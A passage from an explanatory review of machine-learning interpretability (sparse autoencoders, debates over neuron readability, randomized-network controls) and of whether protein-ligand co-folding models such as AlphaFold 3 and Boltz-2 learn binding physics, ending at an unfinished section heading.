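The encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every entry, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_d$, each of which is one entry's direction. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are adjustable offsets. Training minimizes

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

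The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes every active entry, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Researchers keep every column of $W_d$ at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary already contains the right directions and only feature 1 is active. Strengths of (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activations perfectly. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the result, so (2, 1, 1) also rebuilds the activations perfectly. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first solution and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favors the first, which uses only one feature.

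The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of active features. With one active feature of strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid most of this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries and dropping the penalty.

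The loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to label the features afterwards. Like the loss used to train a generative model, it also doesn't measure which features matter to people. It favors features that do more to help rebuild the activations, so if the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, common features displace rare ones, even a rare one that a safety engineer is looking for.

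### What the dictionaries contained

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One autoencoder separated such mixtures into about 4,000 features that were much easier to name, such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

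The following year, the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. One entry was active when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in English, in other languages or in a photograph. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the entry's direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does with that direction at ordinary strengths.

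Sparse autoencoders worked on InceptionV1 too. Its early layers seemed to have curve detectors for only some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a sparse autoencoder found several of the missing detectors as combinations of neurons. The autoencoder also split some of the polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Transcoders, which researchers use to build attribution graphs, came from the same line of research.

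### Where they disappointed

One problem is that the dictionaries leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a model ran on activations rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer, it usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

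Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage as a plain difference in loss. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since each further reduction in loss takes far more training than the last. A dictionary could therefore miss most of a model's features and still get a respectable score. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true, though converting losses into computing power is hard to do properly. He guessed that the method could still be useful.

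His team then tried it on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and published negative results in March 2025. The requests included kinds that the training examples didn't cover. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect. Classifiers that used a few of the autoencoder's entries could fit the training examples but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. This is a fair test of the method, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features ought to generalize better than one built from an unlabeled direction. The dictionary may have divided harmful intent among many entries or failed to capture part of it.

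The team gave this research a lower priority afterwards. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda, Lewis Smith and other team members described a broader shift from reverse-engineering whole models to practical problems where progress can be measured.

Researchers at Stanford had similar results with AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Chris Potts, one of the researchers, later wrote a verse mocking the method. In the annotations, *Methodological disaster zone*, he calls training these autoencoders more art than science.

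None of this refutes superposition, because a model could have far more features than neurons even if a sparse autoencoder is a poor way to find them. But by 2026, researchers had good reason to ask whether they needed a second network to find features.

### The argument that researchers misread the neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that appears in both cats and cars. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and the researchers mislabeled it by naming the objects in the pictures instead of the shape they shared.

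The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it from that combination of neurons, and that to his knowledge no one has published a second such circuit.

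The researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the deep layers, and weak tools for examining those layers. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which gives more direct evidence about superposition. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many types of car. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures of features instead.

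Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons expanding what they detect during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each extension was a reasonable step from the one before, though a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked its least readable neurons, he found that they too had expanded to detect neighboring features.

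Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models in the essay. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

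The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the jump between them is much less dramatic than it looks. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity. The 1.7% figure counts only neurons whose explanations predicted their activity well enough. The 90% figure is based on an estimate of how many jobs a neuron has. The models and the tools also changed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the neurons themselves.

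Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% also depends on some judgment calls and offers it as a rough guide. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could count as one topic or several. Some of its apparently unrelated activity turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the audit missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Even a small remainder includes many poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2–4% of the poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

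### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier work described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In a transformer, a neuron also adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is, and later layers use the result. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows program, examined what neurons add.

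In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when it has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, this neuron looks as odd as the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description of what activates it didn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

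This result doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Facts also remain spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to it.

In November, Goodfire published its own measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero on every pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since even a small rise in a good model's loss can correspond to a lot of training. But the experiment shows that the model depends mostly on a neuron's strong activity, which is also the easiest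 part to describe.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, had three tasks:

- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activity token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
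- It wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Comparison with random text is an easy test, because a description as vague as "something about geology" would often pass. The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

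### Replies to the essay

The most detailed reply so far tests the sparsity result on more models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. As models got larger, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply:

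| Model family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These families don't use experts, and even their largest members needed a larger share than Goodfire's model. Goodfire's cuts also excluded one expert, which is active for every token. inneratom-ai calculates that including that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model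 or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

A neuron can have a clear label even when it is one of 286,000 that contribute to a token, but at that scale, most of the work is figuring out how the labeled neurons combine. In the clock network from the research on addition, for example, someone could correctly label every neuron by the angles that activate it and still not know that the network adds by combining rotations.

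This may be what separates Cammarata from several of his critics. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% must be estimates of different quantities. A very large share of neurons could have recognizable topics even if researchers could derive almost none of the model's behavior from them.

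Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, when the evidence for language models consisted mainly of preliminary audits, but it is less fair since the companion paper. The second criticism still holds. Potts complained that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on real tasks, and readable neurons need to be compared with those methods too.

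Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

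Combinations matter in some networks. In the Manhattan taxi network, some mistakes came from overlap between the patterns for different intersections. Some direct evidence also suggests that neurons aren't the best unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with the principal components of the activations in AlexNet, another early image classifier. The components accounted for more of what the network does and were easier to interpret. AlexNet is old enough that Cammarata's point about architecture might explain this result, but testing that would require repeating the comparison on a modern network.

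A more general worry is the text researchers use for these tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how readable a model looks depends on the data. Researchers first studied models' internals partly to anticipate what the models might do in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web text may fail in those situations, as the star-and-moon classifier failed when the shapes moved.

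On current evidence, individual neurons are probably much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023, and the famous InceptionV1 examples were probably poor evidence for superposition. The case against superposition in general is weaker, because readable neurons don't rule out additional features that exist only as combinations of neurons, and Cammarata's strongest experiments are on image classifiers.

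### The dead salmon

In all these studies, a person or an AI agent looks at what activates a unit and decides whether it makes sense. People are good at finding patterns, including ones that aren't there, so even a label that seems convincing needs to be checked against a comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found task-related activity in the fish's brain. A scan contains thousands of small regions, and if each has a small chance of showing a false effect, some will.

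The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the random network and tested many combinations of activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. This is expected, since 200 tests on noise would produce about ten such results. None of the correlations remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

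Other false findings remain after that correction. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that look readable, and they have also extracted circuits from random networks. A random network scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, so much of the text's structure remains in the activations. A feature label such as "legal language" can therefore be accurate even though the network learned nothing about law.

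The remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. Suppose a probe or a circuit gets a score of $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network. Researchers then randomize the weights $B$ times, repeat the whole procedure each time, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get $\hat{p}$ below 0.05, again if none does as well as the trained one.

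This control greatly changes some familiar results. Linear probes predicted a review's sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than chance, but by the test above, no layer was distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe for the location of place names had an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in its embeddings, but much less than the raw score suggests.

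These results mean that the probe's score is not evidence that BERT gained information about sentiment from its training, though BERT may still have such information. Some of the research on Othello does provide evidence that training made the difference, since the nonlinear probes did much worse on an untrained network than on the trained one.

The right control depends on the claim, and randomizing everything is only one option. Randomizing a single block of layers tests what that block contributes. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything. A random rotation of the activations suits the dispute over neurons because it keeps all the information in a layer but mixes the neurons together. If the rotated units were just as easy to label as the original neurons, there would be nothing special about neurons.

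### From a label to a use

A feature can pass all these controls and still have no effect on the model's output. Cammarata's car-and-dog circuit may be an example. A researcher can tell from the pattern of dog neurons that the picture contains a car. But if Cammarata is right that no later neuron responds to that pattern, the network encodes the car there without using that encoding.

Switching features off to test what a network uses can lead researchers to understate or overstate a feature's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny network as an example. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off $A$ changes nothing, because $B$ still carries the signal, so a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use $A$. Another might keep only $A$, see that the network still works, and conclude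 that $A$ is the whole mechanism, and a third could conclude the same about $B$. These two one-unit circuits are equally simple, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that $A$ has an effect. Doing the same with $B$ shows that both are part of the mechanism. Large networks have many such backups, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal them.

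Another way to test neuron labels is to use them in practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples, roughly as sparse autoencoders had. They did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output pattern changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. So at least some labeled neurons affect the output in the way their labels suggest.

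No intervention on the network can show whether the feature matters outside the model. Suppose the network that detected pneumonia partly from a metal token on the X-ray had a neuron that responded only to the token. Researchers could label the neuron correctly, find nothing like it in random networks, and show that activating it raises the predicted chance of pneumonia. The neuron would be readable, and the network would be using it. But to see that the token is useless for diagnosing a patient at another hospital, researchers would need to know why it was on the scan.

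## Predicting how drugs bind to proteins

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The drug is usually a small molecule that fits into a pocket in the protein, and chemists call any molecule that binds this way a ligand. Chemists know which forces hold a ligand in place, so they can remove those forces and see whether a model's prediction changes.

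### What a co-folding model generates

A co-folding model generates the joint structure of a protein and its ligand. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024. The user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and the software then works in four stages:

1. It searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other organisms, and lines up their sequences position by position. The result is a multiple sequence alignment.
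2. A network called the Pairformer builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which carries information about how far apart they are.
3. A diffusion model turns random atom positions into a structure, using the table as a guide.
4. A separate part of the network estimates how accurate the result is.

The training structures come mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. Researchers score a predicted ligand position, or pose, by its root-mean-square deviation from the experimental one. For $N$ atoms with predicted positions $\mathbf{x}_i$ and true positions $\mathbf{y}_i$,

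$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_i|^2}$$

A predicted pose usually counts as correct if its root-mean-square deviation from the experimental pose is below 2 ångströms (Å), a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. On PoseBusters, a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right without being told where the binding pocket was, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. With the pocket specified, it got over 93% right, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program that tries poses and scores them with approximate physics.

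### Destroying the binding site

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether this accuracy depends on the forces that cause binding. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket hold in place.

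Masters and colleagues changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains lie within 3.5 Å of the ATP. In one version, each became glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the contacts disappeared. In another, each became phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily ring fills the pocket. In the third, each became an amino acid with very different size and polarity. For instance, a positively charged lysine became glycine, and a small alanine became a large tryptophan.

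They also ran physical simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and estimate how likely the ligand is to stay in the pocket:

| Change to the pocket | What the four models predicted | Probability of being bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct binding mode, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold) | 0.61 |
| All glycine | Same binding mode in all four | 0.42 |
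| All phenylalanine | Still biased towards the pocket, with ATP entirely inside it in RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | ATP still in the pocket in all four | 0.00 |

The glycine result is much weaker evidence against the models than the other two. With glycine, ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and it stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so leaving it in place isn't clearly wrong. Several predictions for the other two changes had overlapping ligand and protein atoms, which is physically impossible. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 did respond to one detail by stacking a flat part of the ATP against a newly added tryptophan. That contact is chemically sensible, but the ATP shouldn't have been in the pocket at all.

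Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that, unlike the CDK2 structure, was not in the models' training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again gave nearly the same pose after every change, while RoseTTAFold failed even on the original protein. They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 standard complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and 42% to 52% kept the original pose after the changes. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to a ruined pocket in a substantial minority of cases, but not reliably.

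Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Glucose binds largely through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups, and capping these groups with methyl removes the bonds and adds bulk. In simulation, the probability of staying bound fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group and to 0.06 with two. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved the sugar out gradually as methyl groups were added, while Boltz-1 left it close to the pocket even when fully methylated. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as the expected one, but their simulation suggests that it moved the sugar out too early.

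The researchers also replaced ATP's negative tail with one to three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand when it had three of these groups. RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 barely moved it.

One objection to these tests is that a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere and can't output "this doesn't bind". The archive's examples of ligands in pockets also show successful binding. If a user asks where a molecule sits, the family's usual pocket may be a reasonable guess. This objection explains some of the results, but it doesn't justify overlapping atoms. It also means a chemist can't treat a predicted pose as evidence that the molecule binds.

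### Why the prediction barely changes

Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment is largely responsible. After a few changes to the sequence, the database search will probably return the same related proteins, so most of the network's input stays the same. They also found no correlation between a model's sensitivity to the changes and the number of similar training examples, which fits an explanation based on alignments better than one based only on memorized complexes.

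In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) looked for the cause inside AlphaFold 3. They took 400 proteins without ligands and replaced up to 80% of each sequence with amino acids chosen to be harmful. The predicted fold stayed largely intact until about 40% of the sequence had changed. The activations also hardly changed in the early stages, and the Pairformer's table changed substantially only when between 40% and 70% of the sequence had been replaced. The diffusion model therefore receives a table that still describes the original fold, so it isn't the source of the problem.

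Removing the alignment lowered the average score of the unmutated proteins from 0.94 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the experimental structure. Supplying ten related sequences chosen at random brought accuracy close to normal. Ten nearly identical sequences barely helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all. AlphaFold 3 seems to need examples that show which positions have varied during evolution and which haven't.

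Feldman and Skolnick also copied the table from a very well predicted protein into a poorly predicted one, and the network's estimates of the distances between amino acids became much more certain. So the network uses the table, but its distance estimates can be certain even when they come from the wrong protein.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

The high scores on PoseBusters come mostly from familiar cases. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 by how closely its ligand, the ligand's position and the pocket matched those in a training example. On this scale, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes score above 50.

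AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix all became less accurate as complexes became less similar to their training data. A conventional docking program given the correct protein shape did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones weren't physically harder. The models failed more often at placing an unfamiliar ligand correctly in a pocket they had found than at finding the pocket.

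Škrinjar and colleagues also tried simply copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusting the new ligand to fit. On familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged only the ligand's position. The video generators similarly continued a ball's motion by copying the nearest training case. Boltz-2, a newer model trained on over 25,000 more structures, had more familiar cases to draw on but was no better on unfamiliar ones.

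*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, October 2026) gave a more favorable result. The test used 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data.

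The two findings can be reconciled. All the Mac1 ligands bind in one pocket, and up to 326 Mac1 structures from the same project were public before the models' training cutoff. Kim and colleagues compared ligands by their chemical diagrams, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues also compared their positions in the pocket. Molecules with different diagrams can still make the same contacts with the protein. The Mac1 result therefore shows that the models can place new molecules in a known pocket, which is useful in a drug project, but it is weaker evidence of how they perform on new pockets.

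The models also missed changes in the protein. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a loop moves by about 8 Å to make room for the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* reports a similar problem in two major families of drug targets, where models often predicted the area around the ligand accurately but got the protein's overall state wrong.

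### Newer models

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a developer of AlphaFold 3, acknowledged that the model can struggle with structures unlike its training examples. The company also reported that a successor, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses. The blogger Dubach gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3.

The company hasn't explained how IsoDDE works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it a major advance and said the results on unfamiliar molecules suggest a novel method. Others wondered how much of its performance came from private data, though Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that such data was essential. The benchmark measures similarity only to public structures, so if a model also trained on private ones,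 some "unfamiliar" complexes might have been familiar.

A second advance came from the drug discovery company Genesis. *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) describes a test of Genesis's system, Pearl, on 802 complexes of a viral protein that has few relatives in public databases. A loop next to the pocket has to move about 3.9 Å before any of the ligands fit. Docking into the protein's unbound shape succeeded less than 5% of the time, while Pearl succeeded 78% of the time. Under a stricter limit of 1 Å, Pearl succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 27% for the best competing co-folding model.

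The 78% includes every complex for which any of 25 poses is right. The figure is 55% when only the top-ranked pose counts, which is closer to what a chemist would experience. Besides learned patterns, the system uses physics to guide how it generates poses and to help rank them. In *Pearl* (2025), an earlier version of the system and Boltz-2 both placed an inhibitor of another viral protein in a part of the pocket that training ligands had occupied. The inhibitor actually binds in a part that neither model had encountered.

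Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports the release of an open model and 717 new protein-ligand structures that can be used to test models. Higher accuracy on these structures would show that models handle new complexes better, but researchers would still have to repeat the mutation tests to learn whether a pose depends on the right contacts.

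### Evidence of some physics

Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds, but the evidence on these predictions conflicts. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a study in which Boltz-2 separated real binders from false ones better than docking did, yet its predictions barely depended on the pose or on mutations in the binding site. Kim and colleagues also found that its predictions for Mac1 tracked measured binding strength better than the alternatives but did not correlate with whether the pose was right.

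In other tests, the predictions did respond to mutations. *BoltzOmics* compared them with experiments on mutated proteins and found average correlations of about 0.48 to 0.60, versus about 0.40 for the best docking method. For the original proteins, the predictions' correlation was about 0.75. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* reports a correlation of about 0.81 on a small panel of cancer-related proteins that included drug-resistant mutants. Averaging each drug's known binding strength gave only 0.53. But Boltz-2 underestimated how tightly strong binders bind and overestimated weak ones.

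These were mostly natural mutations, which usually change one amino acid, while Masters and colleagues replaced a whole pocket. A model could learn how common mutations affect binding and still fail on changes unlike any in its training set. The correlations are evidence that Boltz-2 has learned something useful about mutations, but they don't show that it calculates forces.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examines the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate. Ordinary sampling rarely produces unusual shapes, so Hasyim's method keeps the first part of a generation run, slightly changes the random noise in the rest, and repeats this many times. It favors unusual shapes while exploring, then corrects for that bias to recover the model's own probabilities. Boltz-2 generated physically reasonable movements but gave too much weight to shapes close to the crystal structures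 in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and memorized some structures, which fits the mixed results elsewhere.

### What protein language models store

AlphaFold 3 receives evolutionary information in its alignment. A protein language model usually receives a single sequence, so it has to store such information in its weights. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, learned by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of natural sequences.

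If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes a particular change in the other more likely to survive. Over many generations, the two positions vary together, or co-evolve. Learning which positions co-evolve lowers the model's loss and also reveals which parts of the protein touch, even though the model never receives a structure.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, measured what ESM-2 had stored. They changed each position $i$ to every possible amino acid $a$ and recorded the effect on the model's score for every amino acid $b$ at every other position $j$:

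$$J_{i,a,j,b} = \text{score}_{j,b}(\text{sequence with } a \text{ at } i) - \text{score}_{j,b}(\text{original sequence})$$

For a protein of 100 amino acids, this gives four million numbers. Combining the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one shows how strongly the pair is linked. The strongest links tended to be between amino acids that touch, much as they were in older statistical models fitted directly to alignments.

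ESM-2 could also often predict a contact from only short stretches of sequence around the two positions. If the model were computing how the chain folds, the rest of the chain should matter more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it stores pairs of short sequence patterns, or motifs, that tend to interact.

This explains an error that prompted their study. Cells sometimes make a shortened version of a protein, and structure predictors based on language models often predicted the full structure with a piece missing, even when the remainder couldn't plausibly hold that shape. The shortened sequence still contained motifs the model had stored, so the model still predicted their contacts. These statistics do reflect the physics, because contacts in the folded protein helped to produce them, but they describe proteins that survived evolution, so they are less reliable for a sequence that evolution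 would have eliminated, such as one with a ruined binding pocket.

### Features that match binding sites

*InterPLM* (2024) looked for biological concepts in ESM-2 using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. The researchers trained the autoencoders on 5 million proteins. In the smallest ESM-2 model, they expanded the 320 activations at each layer into 10,240 features and compared these features with expert annotations of binding sites, structural motifs and domains (parts of a protein that fold or function as a unit).

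They scored each match by combining two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that lie inside the annotated regions, and recall $R$ is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active. The combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature is active at ten amino acids, eight of them in annotated binding sites, and detects three of the four sites. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.77. *InterPLM* counted scores above 0.5 as matches. At the best layer, 2,548 features matched known concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons. Recent work on ordinary language models would suggest a much smaller advantage over neurons, but this ESM-2 model has only 8 million weights, and there were many more autoencoder features than neurons that could match.

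*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) extended the method by adding a penalty that encourages a feature to be active over neighboring amino acids, because real motifs usually span several. This made the method much better at finding known motifs. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) applied the method to a model with 6 billion weights, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. GPT-5 wrote the labels and assigned 2,984 features to ligand-binding sites. Labels from a language model cover far more features than expert annotations can, but they need separate checks.

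The matches show that the models encode information about binding sites, but there is much less evidence about how they use it. *InterPLM* included an intervention on features for regularly repeating glycines. Strengthening these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at other positions in the repeat. This confirmed that the features help predict a sequence pattern, but it didn't test the binding-site features.

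A binding-site feature might respond to the chemistry of the pocket or to sequences typical of a protein family. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by mutating the pocket, as Masters and colleagues did, and checking whether the feature stays active. ESM-2 doesn't predict where ligands sit, so researchers would have to intervene in a co-folding model to show that such a feature affects a drug's predicted pose.

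Researchers can read pocket locations from co-folding models. *zPocket* (2026) trained small readout networks on the models' frozen features, and these networks found pockets better than all the other methods it tested. However, few of the test pockets were new, and most of the measured accuracy came from pockets similar to known ones.

### What a chemist can rely on

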